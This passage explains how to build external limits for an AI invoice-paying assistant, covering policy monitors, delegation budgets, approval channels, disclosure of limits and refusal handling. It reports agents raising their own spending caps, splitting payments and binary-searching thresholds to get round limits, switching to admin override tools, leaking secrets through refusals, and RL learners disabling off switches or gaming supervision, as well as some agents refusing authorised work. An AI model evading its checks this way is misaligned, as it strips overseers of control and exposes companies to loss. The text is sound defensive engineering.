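A check in the company's own software can take the clerk's instruction into account, but it is only as reliable as the data it reads. A limit is therefore external only if the agent can't change the policy, the facts it refers to, the counters, or people's approvals.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language and monitor built on this division. An agent may ask the monitor to run a tool, but it may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. For the invoice assistant, the division could look like this:

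| What the check reads | Example | Who may write it | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The $500 in L1 | The finance manager | Propose a change |
| Facts | Northgate's account number | The staff who keep the supplier list | Request a lookup |
| Counters | The total paid today | The policy check | Add to it by making a permitted payment |
| Approvals | Permission for one $620 payment | The finance manager | Ask for one |

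Facts are the hardest of these to protect, because many of them arrive through tools while the agent is working. In Agenra, the policy specifies in advance which lookup may supply a fact and which field of the result holds it. The company could require account numbers to come only from a lookup in its supplier list, so an email that claims to quote the list can't supply one. If a later lookup returns a different number, Agenra stops accepting either number for the rest of the task. It can't detect a wrong number in the list itself, so the company has to guard the list as carefully as the policy.

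Agenra also keeps two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, and a call must satisfy both. If the clerk permits two payments and the company permits one, the monitor blocks the second. A deceived or careless clerk therefore can't give the assistant more permission than the company allows.

The separation between agent and monitor is weaker than the rules. Agenra enforces that separation inside a single Python process, so an agent that could run its own Python code there might get around it. A company whose agent can run code should put the monitor in a separate process or on another machine.

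### What Agenra's proofs cover

The program that makes Agenra's decisions is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs. Shivakumar and colleagues proved, among other things, that an agent can't use a permission more often than its quota allows, and that the monitor counts each call against the quota before the tool runs. The proofs cover every possible sequence of calls, which testing could not, but they assume that the monitor handles one call at a time. The proven version took up to about twice as long as an unproven Python version, which added less than two milliseconds to a job of three to five calls.

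The company has to trust the ordinary Python code outside the Lean program. That code translates the policy into Lean, passes on each call and runs the tool, so a bug in it could still send the bank a different amount from the one Lean checked. The proofs also assume that a tool does only what its declaration lists. When the researchers tested a batch tool whose declaration left out a deletion, the monitor let the deletion through.

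A proof can't supply a missing rule either. In the researchers' main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to a colleague. Their first policy required the text to be labelled public but didn't require it to come from the tool that extracts the public part. When they later replayed calls that agents had proposed during trials, this policy allowed five with text from the wrong source. A simpler guard they had written by hand blocked all five, as did the policy once they added the missing rule.

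Agenra's quotas count uses of a permission, not dollars. Agenra could express L1 as a range of permitted amounts, but the company would still need the ledger with reservations for L2.

### When a looser permission blocks a payment

People with authority over a policy can also change it in ways they didn't intend. Suppose the policy contains two permissions, in this order:

1. One payment to Birch Freight.
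2. One payment to Northgate Paper.

Suppose an assistant has two single-use permissions, the first to pay Birch and the second to pay Northgate. Agenra counts each payment against the first permission that covers it and still has uses left, so the assistant can pay Northgate and then Birch. If the finance manager widens the Birch permission to cover either supplier, the payment to Northgate uses it up. The monitor then refuses the legitimate payment to Birch because the remaining permission covers only Northgate. The wider policy would also let the assistant pay Northgate a second time by mistake, which the original policy prevented.

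Agenra tests such changes by trying to prove that the new policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to evaluate the test. It approved all 21 that kept every sequence and none of the 30 that removed at least one. They point out that a change can pass and still be unsafe. Raising an agent's email limit from one to two keeps every old sequence but also permits a second email. Someone still has to decide whether the agent should have that extra authority.

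### Tightening without loosening

An agent may have good reason to tighten a limit, for example after reading a warning about invoice fraud. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system that can tighten its own policy automatically but needs a person's approval to loosen it. The component that proposes changes can write only policy rules, so it can't alter the program that checks its proposals. Progent's solver similarly accepts a new policy automatically only if it allows nothing that the old one didn't.

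Soni also modelled how the system authorises actions and checked all 291 reachable states. In none of them did an action run without a matching single-use permission. To show that the check could fail, Soni deliberately added faults, and the checker then found a four-step way around the permission. The model is small, Soni also wrote the system it describes, and the check does not cover the rule about tightening.

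That rule needs a precise test of what counts as tighter. For L1 alone, comparing two numbers is enough. In the supplier example, though, narrowing the first permission back to Birch lets the assistant pay Northgate and then Birch, which the wider policy refused. Comparing the rules one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer, so a test for policies with quotas has to compare sequences of calls.

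One-way change can also leave the assistant stuck. A line planted in an invoice might persuade it to lower L1 to zero, and it would then pay nothing until somebody restored the limit. The company can avoid this by leaving its own $500 alone and storing the assistant's limit, *s*, separately. The check then allows a payment of *v* dollars only if

v ≤ min(500, s).

The assistant can set *s* to 300 after a fraud warning and raise it again later. Even if it sets *s* to 5,000, no payment above $500 goes through.

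### Delegating to other agents

An agent might also get around a limit by handing the work to another agent with more authority. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets out rules to prevent this. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that it may not combine. When agent pᵢ₋₁ delegates to agent pᵢ, software outside both of them computes the new agent's scope from the old agent's scope and the scope for the new agent's role:

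S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The symbol ⊓ combines two scopes as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it inherits every prohibited pair from both. Suppose the assistant may read and pay invoices, and it delegates to an agent whose role is to read invoices and contracts. The second agent may read invoices but not contracts. If the assistant may not combine reading confidential data with emailing outsiders, the second agent may not either.

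Budgets follow a similar pattern. Let b(p) be an agent's ceiling and c(p) the amount that counts as already consumed. The ceiling can only fall, and consumption carries over:

- b(pᵢ) ≤ b(pᵢ₋₁)
- c(pᵢ) ≥ c(pᵢ₋₁)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

b(pᵢ) − c(pᵢ) ≤ b(pᵢ₋₁) − c(pᵢ₋₁),

so no agent has more left than the agent that delegated to it. Muruaga applies this to a "blast radius", a score for how much harm an agent could do through a resource, and proves that the resources within an agent's reach never grow from one agent to the next. An attacker who takes over the third agent in a chain gets only what that agent could reach. The same arithmetic works for dollars.

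Muruaga tested the whole system on AgentDojo by inserting each attack's tool call directly, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether the model resisted. No attempt to send data out succeeded. In a separate test on ordinary tasks, the rules reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The protection depends on a complete list of prohibited pairs. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, leaving out one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the full list, InjecAgent attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded 60.4% of the time. Paying Northgate the wrong amount also takes only one permitted action, so the delegation rules have to work alongside L1 and L3.

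### One budget and two sub-agents

Suppose the assistant has a budget of $1,000, has spent $300, and delegates the remaining invoices to two sub-agents. The rules for a chain permit this:

| | Ceiling | Counted as spent | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |
| Sub-agent A | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |
| Sub-agent B | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |

Neither sub-agent has more left to spend than the assistant. But if each counts only its own spending, they can spend $1,400 between them, which brings the total to $1,700. Muruaga's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it compares an agent only with those above it in the same chain.

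One remedy is to have all three agents reserve money from the same ledger, as in the case of two simultaneous payments. The other is to divide the $700. If an agent has budget B and has spent c, and its sub-agents receive B₁, B₂ and so on, the condition is

c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B.

Allowances of $400 and $300 meet the condition exactly, since $300 + $400 + $300 = $1,000, and leave the assistant nothing for itself. Two allowances of $700 each do not meet it. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent that delegates meets this condition, all the agents together stay within the first agent's budget, however often they retry. A program can check the condition before any model runs.

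Dividing the money stops each sub-agent from spending the other's share, but it can also leave money with a sub-agent that doesn't need it. Sub-agent B can't pay a $350 invoice with $300, even if A has finished with $100 left. *Agent Contracts* addresses this by holding back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, and returning a finished agent's unused money to a shared pool.

The program that moves money between agents needs the same care as any other counter. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts. An agent with $700 left could have allocated −$500 to a sub-agent and ended up with $1,200. The next version fixed this.

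*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a subtler error that refunds can cause. Suppose sub-agent B stops responding, so the harness treats it as crashed and returns B's $300 to the assistant. The assistant spends the money, and then B, which was only slow, pays a $300 invoice. If A has also spent its $400, the total is $1,300, although every allocation met the condition. Before refunding anything, the harness should therefore cancel B's authority to pay and check whether the bank has already received a payment from B.

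### Approving one action

Some legitimate invoices exceed $500. The company could rewrite L1 so that larger payments need the finance manager's approval. It has to put this exception in the policy, because an approval in a system such as Agenra adds a requirement and doesn't override the other rules.

In Muruaga's design, an approval contains a hash of the action, its target and its parameters. If the manager approves a payment of $620 to the Northgate account ending in 4471 and the assistant then proposes $630, or the same amount to another account, the hash no longer matches and the check blocks the payment. Agenra ties an approval to particular stored values as well as to their contents, so an agent that produces an approved text again needs a new approval even if every word is the same.

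The approval should also work only once and expire before it goes out of date, like the grants that Wu and colleagues propose. Agenra marks an approval as used before the tool runs, and it stays used even if the tool fails. Muruaga tried to use approvals that had expired, that an agent had already used, or that were issued for different parameters or a different session. The system refused all of them.

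Requiring approval doesn't help if the agent can give it itself, so the manager needs to give approval through a channel that the agent can neither read nor operate. In *I-HITL*, a 2026 study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one of 20 runs when the cap blocked their task.

The same researchers worked out what a reliable approval channel requires. They assume the worst case, in which the agent fully controls the person's computer. They prove that if everything the person sends to the bank must pass through that computer, no procedure can both accept every genuine approval and reject every false one. The person therefore needs a trusted device outside the agent's control. The device must also prove that it generated its own cryptographic key, so that the bank can distinguish its signature from one made elsewhere. Their prototype,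 Countersign, is a phone app in which the person approves an action with a button or a biometric check such as a fingerprint.

The approval request on the phone should show the supplier, account and amount from the call that the check will enforce, because a deceived model could describe the payment misleadingly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found 31 in which the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effects.

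### The cost of asking too often

A secure channel can prove that the manager approved a request, but the manager may have done so without reading it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or use a tool. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

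Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. But research by others points in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

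Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't guarantee that people will examine the rest more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

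| | Decided on every action | Set standing rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | about 60% | about 40% |

People in the second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most of the decisions. They then approved more of the unrequested actions than the first group did. Yan didn't establish why, but they may have felt that the system was already protecting them because they had set the rules. No real money was at stake, and Yan added some people to the second group after random assignment had ended. The "never" rules, however, blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

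For a third group in Yan's study, an automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the person for a decision, and people still approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that correctly identifies a doubtful payment may therefore achieve little if it only refers the payment to a tired manager.

For the invoice assistant, this suggests deciding as much as possible in advance. The policy can refuse payments to unknown accounts and allow payments that meet L1 to L3, which leaves the manager with only the few invoices above $500. The manager could also approve these in one daily batch, as long as the approval covers the exact list of accounts and amounts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so people may give more thought to a whole plan, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

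Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off its requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a preference. A system that turns them into a standing permission could therefore loosen a limit that nobody meant to change. If the manager clicks "don't ask again" on a $620 payment to Northgate, L1 no longer applies to Northgate, so the click should get the same review as any other policy change.

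## What the agent knows about its limits and how it acts on it

Once the company has settled who may change L1 to L4, it has to decide how much of them to show the assistant. The check enforces the limits either way, so the choice mainly affects how well the assistant works and what it might give away. The company has roughly six options and can combine several of them:

| What the company discloses | What the assistant receives |
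|---|---|
| Nothing | A blocked payment looks like a technical fault |
| A bare refusal | "Refused" |
| A refusal with its reason | "Refused: today's total would be $1,300 and the limit is $1,000" |
| The policy text | L1 to L4, before it starts work |
| The remaining budget | "$900 paid today, $100 left", updated after each payment |
| A query | An answer on whether a planned list of payments would pass, with no money sent |

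Suppose three invoices arrive from approved suppliers, for $450, $450 and $400. Each is within L1, but together they come to $1,300, which is $300 over L2's daily cap. An assistant that knows about L2 can add them up before it pays any of them. It then pays the two for $450 and asks the clerk about the third. Without knowing about L2, the assistant pays the same two and learns of the cap only when the check blocks the third payment it proposes.

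In both cases $900 has left the account and L2 has held. Knowing the limit matters if the $400 invoice is due today and the other two are due next week. Any two of the three fit under the cap, so the informed assistant can pay the urgent one first, while the uninformed assistant may have already spent the day's budget on the other two.

The policy text alone may not be enough. If another clerk's session paid $300 earlier that morning, only one of the three invoices still fits under the $1,000 limit, but an assistant given the limit without the running total will plan to pay two. The company can avoid this by reading the remaining budget from L2's counter and adding it to the assistant's context.

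A query would let the assistant test its plan before acting. Google's policy engine, Sapien, already has a function, `can_advance`, that tests a proposed call without changing the policy's state. The harness runs it before every call, and a company could give the agent a similar function as a tool. For L2, the query would have to take the whole list of payments, because each of the three invoices passes when tested alone against an empty counter. A positive answer also wouldn't reserve the money, so another session could spend it before the assistant does.

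### Do agents make use of a stated budget?

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They limited how many tool calls an agent could make and built a "Budget Tracker", which begins with guidance on how to use tools when the budget is plentiful or scarce. After each tool result, the tracker adds the number of calls used and remaining. The comparison agents had the same caps but no tracker.

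| Test and model | Cap on tool calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| τ²-Bench (retail customer service), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 in total | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| | 50 in total | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 in total | 36.8% | 55.4% |
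| | 70 in total | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The largest gain was in software repair with a cap of 50 calls. Agents used about 46 calls on average with or without the tracker, so many runs must have come close to the cap. An agent told that it has five calls left can stop exploring and finish its repair, which probably explains much of the gain.

That explanation doesn't work for the other tests. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker averaged about 14 searches and never reached the cap of 100. Liu and colleagues found that it often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and the tracker in effect showed that it could go on. In the customer-service test, the agents without the tracker got identical results with caps of 30 and 50, so the higher cap wasn't holding them back, yet the tracker still helped. The advice might account for this, or any extra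 text in the prompt might have helped, since Liu and colleagues didn't compare the tracker with unrelated text. *Agent Contracts* also put the remaining budget in its prompts, but it changed the number of rounds at the same time.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison between agents that are told their budget and agents that are not. The agent had to repair short Python programs under a token cap, and the harness reported only how many hidden tests each attempt passed. In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on 136 programs, four times each, with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. One version of the prompt stated the budget. Another had a sentence of similar length saying only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

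| Extra sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced? | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% |
| An unrelated fact | Yes | 60.7% |

Stating the budget appears to help by 4.4 percentage points compared with saying nothing, but the unrelated sentence helped by 7.2. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.8-point difference runs from 6.2 points in favour of the unrelated sentence to 0.7 points in favour of stating the budget. Stating the remaining budget after every turn didn't help either, with 58.0% repaired compared with 58.7% for a neutral message. When the cap allowed only one attempt, agents told the budget did 4.2 points worse than those given the unrelated sentence.

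The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an agent with room for only two attempts has very little to plan, while one with 50 tool calls can use them to explore, repair or test. Nabi and colleagues also point out that agents can't reliably estimate their own token use but can count their actions exactly. They tested small, compressed open models and compared the budget message with only one unrelated sentence. That sentence mentioned an evaluation, which may have changed how the agent worked. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt any gain from a budget message that nobody has compared with other text.

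L2 is closer to a cap on tool calls than to a cap on tokens, since the assistant can read three invoices and add up the totals. Neither study tested that kind of budget, but other research suggests that agents often plan poorly even when they know how much they can spend. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), agents answered questions by buying information from a stated budget. Some questions required a route that cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the deep-research tool in none of 115 runs with a budget of 202 units, which was too small for that route. It used the tool once with 370 units and three times with 644. Gemini made the opposite mistake, buying deep research for questions that cheap sources could answer. On 72 such questions, it did this 1.4% of the time with the two smaller budgets and 19.4% with the largest.

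*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more budget a task will need. At each step, an agent had to estimate lower and upper bounds on the budget it still needed and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Five leading agents were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. More capable agents were only slightly better at these predictions (a correlation of about 0.35), but training helped.

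The invoice assistant's model doesn't need to do most of this planning if the company has the harness add up the invoices and put the result in the context: "These three invoices total $1,300. $1,000 remains today."

### Why Sapien shows the agent its policy

Sapien discloses nearly everything about a policy to the agent. After generating the policy, it adds the policy expression, the code of its tests and the generator's explanation to the agent's context, so that the agent can plan calls that satisfy the policy. When it refuses a call, the message names the argument that failed and includes the code of the failed test. For example, if the agent proposes paying an account that isn't on the supplier list, it gets back the code of the `on_file` function and can work out that it should take the account number from the list.

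Tiffany and colleagues expect refusals that include a reason to help in two situations. First, an imperfect policy may block one legitimate way of doing a task but permit another, and the agent can use the reason to find the permitted way. Second, planted text may have misled the agent, and the refusal may prompt it to return to the user's request. Sapien sends refusals to the agent rather than the user because asking the user about every blocked call would leave them to do the enforcement.

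Disclosing a policy doesn't weaken Sapien's security results, because the model that searched for ways around each policy in those tests was given that policy. The attacks that Sapien ruled out therefore fail even when the attacker has read the policy.

Agents in other systems also did better with a reason, although the size of the benefit varies a great deal. Under ActPlane, the kernel-level control, agents were about three times as likely to comply after a violation when they got a reason as when they got only an error. The effect in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tested a policy check with five models, was much smaller:

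| | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Blocked calls fell partly because agents retried refused actions less often. The smallest model named in the results, Qwen3.5-2B, made about 1.9 attempts at each refused action without feedback and 1.4 with it. An agent counted as recovering only if it met the missing requirement, such as by getting the customer's confirmation, and then made the call again. An agent cannot recover in this way when the policy forbids an action outright, which probably keeps the recovery percentages low. The increase in recoveries was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the increase in completed tasks was not (p = 0.13).

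### A known limit as a target

PolicyLayer's *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits* argues for telling the agent almost nothing about its limits. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that checks tool calls, offers arguments but no measurements. It claims that an agent told it may spend £50,000 a day will treat the figure as money to use, and that an agent with a £500 cap per charge will split a blocked £600 charge into two of £300. Its gateway therefore returns "Charge exceeds per-call policy" and never gives the limit.

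*EcoAgent-Bench* gives some support to the first claim. On questions that needed only cheap sources, increasing the budget from 90 to 480 units raised mean spending from 34 to 90 for GPT-5.4, from 122 to 191 for Claude Sonnet and from 116 to 248 for Gemini. Sonnet and Gemini exceeded the 90-unit budget on average, so stating a budget evidently didn't keep them within it. An invoice assistant has less opportunity to spend spare money, because L3 lets it pay only invoices it has read.

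To test the second claim, suppose Northgate sends an invoice for $700. L1 forbids a single payment of that size, but an assistant that knows the threshold could split it into two payments of $350. L2 would allow both if there were no other payments that day.

Hiding the number wouldn't prevent this. PolicyLayer's refusal reveals that the amount was too high, so an assistant would naturally try a smaller one. Even if the refusal gave no reason, an assistant might guess that the amount was the problem. If the company offers a query, the assistant can find L1's threshold exactly, without paying anybody, by repeatedly testing an amount halfway between one that passes and one that fails. Ten queries would be enough to find any whole-dollar limit below $1,000.

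The weakness is in L1, which limits the size of a payment when the company also wants a person to look at large invoices. L3 fixes this by requiring each payment to match the total on an invoice, so the check rejects both $350 payments for a $700 invoice. An assistant that has read all four limits can work out that no permitted payment will settle this invoice and that it has to ask the finance manager. Northgate could still send two invoices of $350 for a single delivery. To catch that, the company would need another rule, such as a limit on the total for each order.

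Secrecy is more useful when a rule only approximates what the company wants to prevent. A bank that looks for unusual payment patterns has good reason not to publish them, because a fraudster could avoid them and the bank has no exact rule to use instead. L1 to L3 are exact enough that the company can safely disclose them.

PolicyLayer goes further, claiming that the safest agent doesn't know anybody is governing it. That may be hard to arrange if the agent's calls are sometimes refused. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) cites evidence that leading models can infer hidden monitoring from blocked calls alone.

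### What a refusal can give away

A better argument for saying less is that a refusal can reveal confidential information. Suppose the finance manager has suspended Northgate over suspected fraud, and the check gives that as its reason for refusing a payment. The assistant might then write to Northgate to explain the delay and so tip off the people under suspicion, even if it meant well and had read no planted text.

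Chinaei uses the term "causality laundering" for a way an attacker could exploit the same channel. Planted text leads an agent to request protected data. The check refuses the request, but the agent may still learn that the data exists or that somebody has restricted it. The agent then includes that fact in a message it is allowed to send. A monitor that labels data misses this leak because the refused call returned no data to label.

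His defence, ARM, keeps a graph of the session. The graph has a point for each tool call, each piece of returned data and each field within that data, with links that show which call produced which data and which data went into which later call. ARM also adds the refused calls, which many monitors leave out:

1. When ARM refuses a call, it adds the call to the graph with the reason for the refusal.
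2. It links the refused call to the next call the agent proposes. Chinaei calls this a counterfactual link, because the next call might have been different without the refusal.
3. Before any call runs, ARM traces the graph backwards from it. If the trace reaches a refused call through a counterfactual link, ARM blocks the new call.

The trace follows data through any number of steps. If the agent's next call encodes the fact of the refusal as a number, and a later email uses that number, ARM blocks the email too.

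ARM uses the same graph to rate how trustworthy a call's inputs are. It ranks sources in five levels, from least to most trusted: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's input and the operator's instructions. A call gets the lowest level of any data that led to it, and by default ARM blocks the call if that level is below trusted tool output. Because each field can have its own level, ARM can accept the name in a contact record but reject the email address that an outsider supplied.

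The counterfactual link is a guess based on timing. Nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model's next step, so ARM assumes that it did, and Chinaei accepts that this will sometimes block harmless calls. This could seriously hinder the invoice assistant. After the check refuses the $400 payment, the assistant's most useful next step is to ask the clerk, but if it does that through a messaging tool, ARM's rule as published would block the message. The blocked message would then count as a new refusal and make the next call suspect too. The rule would also miss a revealing message sent several calls later if it used no data from the linked call.

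Chinaei tested each of ARM's three features with one attack: the leak through a refusal, untrusted text that passed through a formatting tool, and the contact record with an untrusted address. ARM blocked all three attacks, while a version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. These three constructed attacks can't show how often ARM would interrupt ordinary work.

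The company could keep most of the benefit by applying the counterfactual rule only to messages that leave the company. It can also choose what the refusals reveal. In one of Chinaei's examples, an agent learns that a file exists because the refusal reads "permission denied" rather than "file not found". If the check returns the same message in both cases, the agent can't tell them apart. For Northgate, the check could return "This payment needs the finance manager's review" and record the suspicion of fraud only in its log. It should use the same wording for other payments that need review, or the wording will reveal the suspicion. L1 and L2 contain nothing secret, so the check can fully explain refusals based on them.

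### After a refusal

Suppose the check has refused the $400 payment because of L2. The assistant can replan and leave the invoice for tomorrow, or ask the clerk or the finance manager what to do. It can retry the same call, which is pointless until the counter resets. It can also stop and report that one invoice remains unpaid, or try to make the payment another way, such as through the bank's website.

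Replanning or asking makes sense here because the payment will be allowed tomorrow. If L3 blocked the payment because the account number doesn't match the supplier list, waiting won't help, and the assistant should use the number on the list or report a possible fraud. If the refusal gives no reason, the assistant can't tell the two cases apart.

An agent can also stop in the wrong way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores how agents respond when an essential tool keeps failing. The agent passes if it reports the failure and says it can't complete the task. It fails if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete, or if it invents the missing information.

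Models differ widely in how they take a refusal, and the newest ones don't always respond best. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents couldn't answer. With an ordinary search tool, the agents often copied an answer from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then had the tool refuse, with an explanation, and compared this with an instruction in the prompt:

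| Models | Declined to answer, ordinary tool | With an instruction in the prompt | With a refusal from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

When the tool refused, the first group's rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The refusal had little effect on the two larger Claude models, which responded more to the prompt. A sixth agent, Search-R1, declined to answer in under 1% of cases even when the tool refused.

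These agents could ignore the refusal because nothing stopped them from writing an answer. A refused payment stays unpaid even if the assistant ignores the refusal. But the assistant can still tell the clerk that it paid all three invoices, so the harness should show the clerk the bank's confirmations and not rely on the assistant's summary.

Retrying after a refusal is mostly a nuisance, because clearly no money has moved. After a timeout, a retry can pay the invoice twice unless it reuses the first attempt's identifier. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) examined how models handle this in 1,728 decisions on four made-up software tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the tool also offered a string labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the right identifier every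 time. Double payments shouldn't depend on how a field is labelled, which is another reason to have the harness attach the identifier, as it does for L2.

The most dangerous response to a limit is to look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token, and as most models in the Cornell Tech and Yale study did when they raised their own spending caps. In a smaller example from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-4B tried to update a website through the standard tool, which was down for maintenance and returned a message to retry in 120 seconds. The agent switched to an administrator's override tool. A version of the same model that the researchers had trained to consider privileges chose differently at that step.

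Some agents stop even when they could easily go on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents by asking them to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access to agents. The credentials worked, and there was no barrier other than the notice. Claude Code agents gave the notice more weight than the prompt's claim that they were authorised, and declined to continue. A company can't treat such a notice as enforcement, for the same reasons that it can't rely on a rule in the prompt.

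### Whether a learner ignores a constraint or avoids it

*Search Engines Never Say No* links Search-R1's behaviour to its training, which rewarded exact answers but never "unknown". *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a mathematical account of how such differences can arise from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

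The usual model of this is a Markov decision process. In each state *s* the learner takes an action *a*, receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s′*. Its policy π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it chooses *a* in *s*. (This is a different use of the word from a company's policy.) Langlois and Everitt add one function to the model,

P_A(*a* | π, *s*),

which is the probability that *a* is the action actually executed. Without interference, this equals π(*a* | *s*). With a constraint that allows only some actions, it is zero for all the others. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

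L1 fits this model. Suppose a learner that receives a $620 invoice proposes the full payment with probability 0.7 and asks the manager with probability 0.3. The check replaces the forbidden payment with no payment, so the executed action is "no payment" with probability 0.7 and "ask" with probability 0.3.

If the constraint limits its reward, a learner could increase that reward in two ways. It could steer towards states where the constraint is weaker, for example by disabling an off switch. Or it could change what it proposes to avoid triggering the constraint, as with the two payments of $350. Whether it learns to do either depends on what its learning algorithm optimises.

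The widely used algorithm Q-learning estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action, which satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over all next actions *a′*. P_A doesn't appear in this equation. The maximum includes actions that the constraint would block, so the algorithm learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. A learner trained this way keeps proposing the forbidden action and never learns to get round the constraint.

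Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses one next action in place of the maximum. In a modified-action process, that can be the action the policy would choose ("virtual" Sarsa) or the action actually executed ("empirical" Sarsa). Virtual Sarsa ignores the constraint, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interference but not interference with the current action, so it may learn to avoid states where the constraint applies. Evolution strategies, which test many policies and keep those with the highest total reward, can learn to avoid the constraint in both ways.

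Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small simulated world. In the first test, the learner chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the learner chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. In the second test, the learner could disable its off switch. In the third, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later actions mostly random.

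| Algorithm | Behaviour under supervision | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw, got caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stayed in simulation and exploited the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Worked honestly in simulation, exploited the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

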